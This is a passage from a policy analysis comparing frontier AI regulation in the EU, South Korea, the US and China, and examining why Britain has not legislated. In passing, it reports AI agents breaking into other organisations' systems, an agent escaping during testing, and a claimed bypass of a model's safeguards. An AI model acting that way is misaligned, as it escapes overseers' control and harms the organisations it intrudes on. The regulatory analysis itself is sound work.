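Both criticisms can be right, because the Act can impose paperwork on many ordinary products while doing little to make a frontier developer change a dangerous model. ITIF's objection to computing thresholds is reasonable, since a model trained with less computing power can still be dangerous. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission designate smaller models, whereas South Korea's additional criteria appear to narrow the group of covered models further.

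The grace period itself is defensible, since the ministry settled the decree less than a month before companies had to comply, and many of them had never dealt with AI regulation. But the ministry could have suspended the fines and still investigated. Officials would then have learned which duties companies misunderstood and which they ignored. Suspending both has made it harder to know whether the law works.

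### Comparing dates, duties and powers

The table compares the duties that each law imposes on developers of the largest models.

| Comparison | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Date promised and date applied | 2 August 2025 for both | 22 January 2026 for both |
| Duties enacted and duties in force | All in force, except that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | All in force |
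| Powers granted and powers used | Granted from 2 August 2026; information requests in August and October 2026, no fine | Granted from 22 January 2026; investigations and fines suspended until at least 22 January 2027 |

Both governments met their deadlines for frontier developers, and each gave developers about a year when they had duties but faced no fines. The EU wrote that year into the Act in 2024, and it ended on the planned date. South Korea's ministry announced its grace period after parliament passed the law, and set no fixed end beyond "at least one year". South Korea therefore falls short in using its enforcement powers, and the gap will grow if the ministry extends the period.

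The EU does worse when judged on the whole AI Act. The duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses will apply 16 months late, and those for systems in regulated products 12 months late. No authority can enforce either set of duties yet. Job applicants screened by AI have more reason to complain about delay than people worried about frontier models.

Unused powers are the hardest evidence to interpret, because a regulator may issue no fines when companies comply, when it is still investigating or when it does not want to act. The best check is to see how the regulator responded to a known incident. In the EU, the break-in at Hugging Face allows this check. South Korea's grace period rules out a similar one for now.

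| Jurisdiction | Promise | Legal force of the home rules | Whom the rules bind | Whether anyone applies them | Reason for any shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Lead the way, with partners, on a global AI framework, September 2023; dated duties in the AI Act, 2024 | Binding law; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Developers, sellers and users of AI | AI Office: information requests, formal proceedings planned, no fine on a model developer | Legislators: standards and national authorities not ready |
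| France | No promise found of binding national rules on developers | Binding EU law; no binding provision of its own on general-purpose AI | As in the EU | The AI Office supervises model developers | No shortfall against a promise of its own |
| South Korea | Recognised a role in setting frameworks for frontier risks, May 2024; Framework Act, December 2024 | Binding law, in force since January 2026 | Developers and companies that offer AI products | Investigations and fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Ministry: companies need time to prepare |

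## The United States and China: where the most capable models are built

The EU can fine a foreign AI developer, and Australia plans to impose duties on developers that operate in its market. The United States and China could do more, because the companies that build the most capable models are based there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot are getting close to them. A binding duty in either country could apply while a company was still training a model, and could cover models that the company never sells.

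As far as their published rules show, neither the American nor the Chinese government requires developers to assess their models for the extreme risks that governments have discussed at summits. The American government claimed to lead on AI safety in 2023 and stopped making that claim in 2025. The Chinese government has claimed leadership more strongly each year and regulates its AI companies closely, but mostly for purposes other than reducing extreme risks.

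### The American promise and its withdrawal

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to inform the government and share their safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. In London that week, Vice-President Kamala Harris said the administration wanted what it did at home to serve as a model for international action.

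This claim to lead was backed by a binding rule on developers, but the rule only required them to submit reports and gave officials no new power to stop a release. It also rested on an executive order, because Congress had not passed a law. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The AI Safety Institute, which came out of the same order, continued under other names. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its title in June 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with companies. But MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists one task that does not fit that description, representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation"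 of American technology by foreign governments.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is still about $10 million a year (Associated Press, 2026), which probably covers a smaller share of the testing needed now that models are far more capable. In October the White House was planning to take on three of the institute's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official there blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

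### Voluntary testing since June 2026

Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, opens with a claim to lead the world in AI because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme with three steps:

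- Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

The last step is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check which models the agency has designated or how they performed.

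The US government has other ways to act against a model. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the government temporarily halted two Anthropic models in June for security reasons. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes what is probably the same episode, in which brief export controls blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals. They can take a model off the market abroad, but they do not give developers a safety standard to meet beforehand.

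After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, the White House also asked companies for new promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk, and OpenAI's president. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, commission independent assessments, and set up board committees to receive the auditors' reports. These promises are more specific than the White House pledges of 2023, but as described, the accord doesn't oblige anyone to show the reports to the government.

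A few days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate the government's work toward the industrial goal of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

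### The United States at the G20

The American government also opposes new international bodies to oversee AI. Before G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press them not to set up any. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, noted that the Americans wanted to prevent the creation of institutions that could write rules, rather than propose rules they preferred.

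The ministers endorsed an American text, the Carolina Principles, the next day. Lutnick said every G20 country had backed it, and Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said China had signed. Business Standard and InfoCom reported that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. But *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) contains no such request and does not mention AI by name. American officials may have dropped the request during the negotiations, or reporters may have relied on a summary.

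The ministers agreed to milder principles. Under them, governments should apply existing sector rules where appropriate, limit new regulation to gaps that existing law can't fill, and consider the cost of delaying a technology. The G20 (2026) ministerial statement calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, while allowing for international discussions. A country could accept all of this and still require developers to test for loss of control, since few existing laws deal with that risk. G20 leaders have not yet adopted the principles. The leaders will meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*.

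Trump's own position is firmer than the G20 text. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that called for care.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has been more willing than the president to consider binding rules, but it has not passed any for frontier developers. By August 2026 the current Congress had passed only one AI measure, a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes and "revenge porn", according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. That law applies to the people who spread the images and the platforms that host them.

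By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would require of developers.

The FRONTIER Act has gone furthest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the commerce secretary could also suspend a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic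 risk". Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. It would mainly require disclosure and audits, with the power to suspend development in an emergency.

The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, the kind of licence that Trump ruled out in his June order. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months.

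None of the three is law. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### State laws

The binding duties on American frontier developers come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, matters most because many of the leading companies are based there. Its main duties apply to developers above the 10^26 threshold with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general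 can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law leaves developers to choose their own risk thresholds, and it gives California no power to stop a release. Its definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without hurting anyone may not count.

New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws too. Saxena reported in September that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would replace all three states' laws, but Transformer found that none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. The Trump administration has taken a harder line, with the president ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

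State laws need their own entry in the country record because they impose the country's most important duties on AI developers. These duties should not be credited to the federal government, which did not write them and has tried to get rid of some of them.

### How a gap can close without new rules

In 2023 the US federal government said its rules should be a model for others, and it had a modest rule for developers. As of December 2026 it has no such rule and says it does not want one, so the gap between its claims and its policy is close to zero. By that measure alone, the United States, like Singapore, does better than Australia.

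A government can close the gap between its ambitions and its policy either by adopting the rules it promised or by dropping the promise. Burnham could close most of Britain's gap by disowning Labour's pledge of binding regulation, and no developer would have to do anything differently.

Dating every change to both the promise and its legal force distinguishes the two cases. In the United States, Trump withdrew the promise and the rule together in January 2025. Because Biden had made the promise, it should be recorded as "withdrawn by a successor", so that readers don't mistake consistency between promise and law for protection.

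Trump has made smaller, checkable commitments of his own. He signed the accord, so observers can fairly ask in a year whether the companies commissioned the independent assessments, though the only public evidence may come from the companies.

### China's proposals abroad

The Chinese government has been building its claim to lead since October 2023, when Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The stated aims are cooperation and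 AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining traction.

Xi made his fullest public statement on AI risk the day after the signing, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another DigiChina contributor, believes this was his first mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that it clearly shows concern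 about what safety researchers mean by the phrase, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology.

The speech is a weak promise. Xi told his audience what "we should" do, but he gave no date, named no act and did not say who would be bound. His only claim about China itself was that the government was "continuously improving" its laws, which almost any new regulation would satisfy. China also did not join two texts that came closer to rules for frontier models, the ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024 and the Paris call in November 2026.

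### China's rules at home

Xi's government can point to far more binding AI regulation than Trump's can.

| Rule | In force | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can influence public opinion; let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media) | January 2023 | Label synthetic content; verify users' identities |
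| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; pass a security assessment and register before launching public services that can influence opinion |
| Measures on labelling AI content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden markers in the file's metadata |

China's interim measures come closest to imposing a duty on developers. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, so the rules are being applied. No American federal law requires a company to submit a model for testing before release.

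Judging a safety claim requires knowing what the tests cover. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a list of 31 risks in its basic security requirements for these services. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of personal rights. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, sample at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The committee also advised companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no tests for these risks.

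In keeping with this purpose, the interim measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without undergoing the assessment. If an agent escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, the measures would not have required anyone to examine it beforehand.

China's rules for the risks Xi described are mostly soft law. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told DigiChina in July 2026 that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", or general-purpose models. She thinks officials saw the safety of these models as a distant concern while Chinese developers lagged,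 and that this is changing as the developers approach the frontier. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

### Checking what a rule is for

China would rank well ahead of Britain, Canada or the American federal government on a count of binding duties, but its strictest duties mainly serve to control information, which is not the aim Xi described in Shanghai. An assessor should therefore record, for each binding rule, what brings a company under it and what officials check. In China, influence over public opinion triggers the assessment and officials look mostly at the content of answers, neither of which shows whether people could shut the model down.

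The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a "safety assessment" in an English translation may refer to censorship, data protection or dangerous capabilities. Readers can tell which by looking at what the assessment tests.

China arguably deserves more credit. Filters that stop a chatbot from giving illegal advice can also block some requests for help with weapons. More importantly, the authorities already have a list of AI services offered to the public, staff who assess them and the power to refuse a launch. They could add tests for dangerous capabilities without creating a new regulator, a step Britain and the United States have debated for years. Until the government publishes a rule that applies this capacity to frontier risks, however, it should be credited only for having the capacity to address them.

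### What the two governments have agreed with each other

Trump rejects global rules but has accepted some cooperation with China. The two presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the channel is meant to let each country alert the other to serious incidents, and that the two also expect to share methods for testing models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, said the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

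The alert channel has a weak point on the American side because no federal law requires a frontier developer to tell officials when a model causes an incident. Officials depend on companies' voluntary reports, or on reports that California collects for its own purposes, to learn of incidents they could pass on.

| Line | United States, 5 December 2026 | China, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | November 2023: domestic rules as a model for others, withdrawn by a successor in January 2025. September 2026: voluntary accord with companies, including independent assessments | July 2026: laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI under human control, no date and nobody named |
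| Legal force of the home rules | Federal: no binding law on frontier safety, three proposals before Congress. States: binding law, including SB 53 | Binding rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labelling. Soft law on frontier risks |
| Whom the rules bind | State laws bind large frontier developers | Companies that offer services to the public in mainland China, including developers that do so, and online platforms |
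| Whether anyone applies them | Federal agencies test models when companies agree. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 | The Cyberspace Administration assesses and registers services, mainly for content. No binding duty found on loss of control |
| Reason for any shortfall | No federal shortfall against a current promise. Government's reason for having no rules: they would stifle innovation | No official reason found. Lu: officials saw the risk as distant while Chinese models lagged |

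## Pressures from abroad that keep governments from legislating

The last line of the country record, the reason for any shortfall, is the hardest to fill in. British ministers have given three reasons since 2023 for not passing an AI law. Their critics often say that ministers put the bill off to please the United States. Other governments deal with the same American companies and president, so if this explanation holds for Britain, it may hold elsewhere.

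### How to test a cause

Four checks help separate a likely cause from a merely plausible one. The simplest is the order of events. A foreign government's objection cannot explain a delay that began before anyone expected the objection. Ministers may, however, react to a foreign election result before the winner takes office.

Insiders' accounts are another check. People who took part in a decision know more about it than outsiders, but they may also want to defend their own side. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes Japan's promise in 1978, after American pressure, to aim for faster growth. An official from the finance ministry, which had opposed the policy, attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". An official from the trade ministry, which had wanted it, guessed fifty-fifty.

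An assessor can also compare a country before and after the supposed cause appeared. If the government behaved the same way in both periods, the cause probably did little. Finally, the assessor can look for a similar country where the cause was present but the outcome was different. If one exists, the cause is not enough by itself, though it may still have had some effect.

Even together, the checks can't show for certain what a government would otherwise have done. Putnam conceded that this is harder to establish than what governments promised and carried out.

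### Two-level games

Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, wanted to explain why the 1978 summit in Bonn had worked so well. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national output, Japan promised to try for 7% growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these commitments.

Putnam argued that each government already contained a faction that wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured a stimulus but could not easily get it past his finance ministry and the central bank, so he let other countries push him into it.

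Putnam described such bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments at one level and with domestic parties, ministries and interest groups at the other. A country's "win-set" is the range of international agreements that would gain enough support at home, and a deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap. Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because that suits it, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get the agreement through at home. Outsiders may struggle to tell these apart, because a leader who has changed his mind can blame his parliament.

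Foreign pressure can also "reverberate" in domestic politics by tipping the balance between groups that already disagree. Putnam expected this to happen more often in countries that depend heavily on others, though pressure can also cause a backlash.

British ministers promised voters an AI law but faced foreign pressure against it. In most of Putnam's cases, foreigners demanded action, but the same reasoning applies. It implies that American disapproval will stop a bill only if some people in the British government already disliked it, and that Britain is more likely to give way the more it depends on the United States.

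Putnam also noticed that leaders gain publicity from summits whether or not they agree to anything difficult. He thought Western summits were increasingly designed to get this publicity while avoiding deals that would be hard to win support for at home. A government could therefore benefit from hosting an AI summit without intending to pass a law.

### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the Stanford sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a different reason why public commitments and daily practice diverge. They argued that organisations such as schools and hospitals adopt departments, programmes and procedures partly because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Conforming brings legitimacy and money, even if the procedures don't improve the work.

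The expected procedures often conflict with practical needs. An organisation can avoid the conflict by "decoupling", or keeping its formal structure separate from what its staff actually do. It then has a reason to keep its goals vague and minimise inspection, since a close look would expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan gave the example of hospitals that try to ignore their own cure rates. They did not regard decoupling as fraud, because staff may sincerely believe in the structure and work hard to make things run.

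Meyer and three colleagues later applied the idea to governments in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997). They argued that states copy ministries, policies and institutions from shared international models, often without asking whether they suit local conditions. After UNESCO chose to report school enrolment in a six-year primary stage and two three-year secondary stages, many countries organised their schools that way.

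| Question | Two-level games | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Why promise to lead? | A summit brings a leader publicity and may help one faction at home | Other governments and the public expect a modern state to have an AI safety policy |
| What should happen to a promised bill? | Officials draft it, and ministers fight over it | Ministers feel little need to draft it, because the promise has already earned approval |
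| What should foreign pressure do? | Strengthen people in government who already agree with it | Spread the same institutions and statements to many countries |
| What would count against it? | A government united behind a bill drops it under pressure | Many governments enforce and measure what they announced |

The spread of AI safety institutes fits decoupling well, since governments with very different needs created similar bodies within a few years. The British institute fits less well because its staff test models and publish results, inspection that a purely ceremonial body would avoid. Decoupling may better describe the rest of British policy, especially the white paper's principles, which no law obliged regulators to apply.

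Observers can describe almost any gap between words and rules as decoupling after the fact, but the theory also doesn't explain why one government eventually legislates and another does not. Meyer and his colleagues partly answered this by arguing that when a state fails to carry out a policy that the wider world approves of, groups inside the country take it up and call for national action. Parliament's human rights committee did something similar when it asked for an AI bill.

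### Alignment with Washington

The timing partly supports the American explanation. Labour made its pledge in June 2024, while Joe Biden was president, and the King's Speech weakened it in July, four months before Donald Trump won the election. Ministers then missed their target of publishing a short bill before Christmas. Trump's victory could explain the missed target and the later delays, but not the weaker wording, which came before it.

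The main evidence from insiders is a February 2025 Guardian report. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* summarises the report and attributes the repeated delays to fears of a backlash from the new American administration. The two anonymous sources it quotes disagreed about whether a bill existed. A senior Labour source said there were "no hard proposals" for the legislation, while another suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas but that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

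Which theory fits better depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If the bill was ready, ministers held back a real measure, which would fit Putnam's account. If there were no proposals, the government had promised a law without working out its contents. That looks more like decoupling, and the American reaction may have been a convenient excuse.

Several other publications repeat the explanation without adding much evidence, and they mostly comment on a single Guardian report based on unnamed insiders. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chaired a Commons committee, was concerned about the delay, but it relies on the Guardian's sources for the claim that ministers wanted to please Trump. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes media coverage linking the delay to Britain's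 refusal to sign the Paris statement and its wish to avoid tariffs. The law firm Lewis Silkin's view is informed, but it wrote in early 2026 only that it suspected a "Washington effect", in which American caution discourages other governments from legislating.

Britain's record before Trump's return weakens the explanation further. Rishi Sunak's government decided against an AI law in 2023, when the American administration wanted its domestic measures to serve as a model for others. Britain therefore had no AI law whether Washington favoured or opposed rules. Trump's influence may help to explain why Labour did not change this, but it can't explain Sunak's decision.

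Fear of Washington also does not easily explain what ministers did next. In June 2025 they replaced the short testing bill with plans for a wider one that also covered copyright. American developers had already agreed to voluntary testing but had much to lose from stricter copyright rules, so a government mainly worried about offending them would have done better to keep the short bill.

A shift in mood against regulation may also have affected both countries at once. Fuelle and Lang recount that by July 2025, 44 European chief executives had called for a delay to the EU's AI Act, Virginia's governor had vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, and Texas had removed the high-risk provisions from its own bill. European governments were worried about growth for their own reasons, so the UK could have moved in the same direction as the US without following it.

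American pressure therefore belongs in the British record under other people's explanations, as a probable contributor to the delay from late 2024 onwards.

### Trade deals and investment

Trade gave Britain a concrete reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Trump announced broad tariffs in the spring of 2025. In May the two governments agreed the outline of a deal that reduced some of them, and in September they signed a technology agreement covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Neither text barred Britain from regulating AI developers. The bill was delayed before either was agreed, so any effect trade had on the delay must have come from the hope of a deal. American officials paused the technology agreement that December during a wider trade dispute, which suggests that holding back on AI had not protected Britain much.

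There is better evidence for ministers' concern about investment, which one of the Guardian's sources gave as the reason for holding back the bill. That concern also fits Labour's decisions to designate data centres as critical national infrastructure and to plan AI Growth Zones, where companies could build such centres faster. Computing points out that Britain already had some of the world's highest electricity prices, which made running a data centre there expensive.

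The economic argument against the short bill was weaker than this suggests. The duty to submit models for testing would have applied to any company offering a powerful model in Britain, wherever its data centres were, so a company could not have avoided it by moving a data centre to France or cancelling one. Electricity prices and planning rules probably matter far more to decisions about whether and where to build data centres.

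But investors may read a law as a sign of stricter rules to come, and a company can withhold investment as a protest. Ministers' fears could therefore have delayed the bill even if they overestimated the economic damage. Government concern about investment also predates Trump, since Sunak's government cited the need to encourage innovation as a reason not to rush.

### How foreign testers lost access to American models in 2026

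Britain's dependence on models built elsewhere became much more visible in 2026. In April, Anthropic released a powerful new model called Mythos only to a limited group of organisations because of its hacking abilities. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

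On 12 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and the government wanted time to strengthen its own systems. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off all its customers.

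The effects reached governments that had negotiated access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days. Britain was better placed because its institute had tested both new models before their release, as a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (*Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*). On 26 June Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

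In September the restrictions affected the institute directly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British testers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

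Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That appears to conflict with the institute's earlier access to Mythos and Fable, and with de Zoete's statement that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

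On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as an American reversal, and the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. It remains unclear how much access the institute lost or regained. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement doesn't show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

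When a journalist asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Whether dependence explains the missing law

The interruption came too late to cause the delays of 2024 and 2025, but it points to a possible reason for caution. A government that relies on voluntary access to American models may not want to antagonise the companies or the White House. However, there is no sign that Washington restricted access to punish anyone for regulating. American officials said they were protecting their own systems, and the June controls applied to both the EU, which has a binding AI law, and Britain, which does not.

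Holding back on legislation did not protect Britain from the September request either. The institute probably got early access because of its skill and its relationship with the companies, since Anthropic gave it Mythos before the EU had negotiated access. But the White House could override that relationship with a request.

A British law requiring developers to submit their models would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a legal reason to decline an informal American request. It would have been nearly useless against formal export controls, because a company could not have obeyed both governments and would probably have stopped offering the model in Britain.

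American policy was also so unpredictable that it weakened the case for aligning with it. The Trump administration promised light regulation, then blocked two models and lifted the block within three weeks. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes models, chips and infrastructure as new ways for the United States to influence its allies. Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) describes a drawback for Washington, which wants to export American AI while other countries increasingly want their own.

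Dependence has so far pushed Britain more clearly towards building technology than regulating it. In the June debate, the minister cited £1.6 billion for British AI capabilities, with £500 million for investment in companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. In Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, Robert Trager and his colleagues treat access to frontier models as a question of national resilience. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) adds that sovereign control of AI is a complex problem.

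Losing access may even have made legislation more attractive. In the speech announcing the return of access, Narayan also promised to amend the cyber security bill to address loss of control and AI-driven attacks, including the reporting of serious incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The October clause on inspecting AI companies reportedly covers less, but ministers proposed it while Trump was still rejecting international rules.

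### South Korea as a counterexample

South Korea legislated on AI despite facing much of the same pressure as Britain. It is an American ally that exports a great deal to the United States, Trump's tariffs threatened those exports in 2025, and its government wants AI investment. Its parliament passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, a few weeks after Trump's election, and the government brought the law into force a year after he took office.

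Timing limits the comparison between South Korea and Britain. South Korea's parliament passed its AI law before Trump returned to office, so the ministry only had to carry it out, and abandoning it would have taken another vote. Britain's Labour government had no such law when he returned, and ministers would have had to start an argument with Washington to get one.

American developers have little reason to object strongly to South Korea's law, because its strictest duties apply to few companies and the ministry has suspended its already small fines. Britain's short bill would have required them to hand over their most powerful models to a government laboratory, which South Korea does not firmly require of anyone.

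South Korea's example therefore greatly weakens the claim that American pressure explains why Britain has no AI statute at all, since British ministers could have passed a mild one. It does much less to weaken the narrower claim that fear of the US government kept Britain from making tests compulsory. Australia could become a better test of the narrower claim, because its planned duties on frontier companies include independent evaluation and its government faces the same American president. If Australia's parliament passes those duties and the companies stay, British ministers will find it harder to blame the US government for Britain's lack of a law.

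## Causes at home: politics, lobbying, capacity and public opinion

South Korea passed an AI law while facing much of the same American pressure as Britain, so Britain's lack of one probably has some domestic causes. Ministers, campaigners and academics have suggested many, and most sound plausible. As with foreign pressure, checks such as the order of events and comparison with other countries help to show which of the suggested causes held up the bill and which were merely present at the time.

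### Economic growth

In an article for Queen Mary University of London soon after the Paris summit of February 2025, University of Manchester researchers Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke doubted that Keir Starmer's government had refused to sign the summit statement just to please Donald Trump. They argued that British AI policy had swung between reducing risks and maximising growth since 2017, and that Labour had returned to prioritising growth of its own accord.

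Their main evidence is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which ministers commissioned from the investor Matt Clifford in July 2024, before Trump's election, and published the following January. Clifford called light regulation a "source of strength" and advised Britain to keep its advantage over more heavily regulated places. Ministers were also telling regulators in other fields to do more for growth, and they forced out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, whom they saw as an obstacle.

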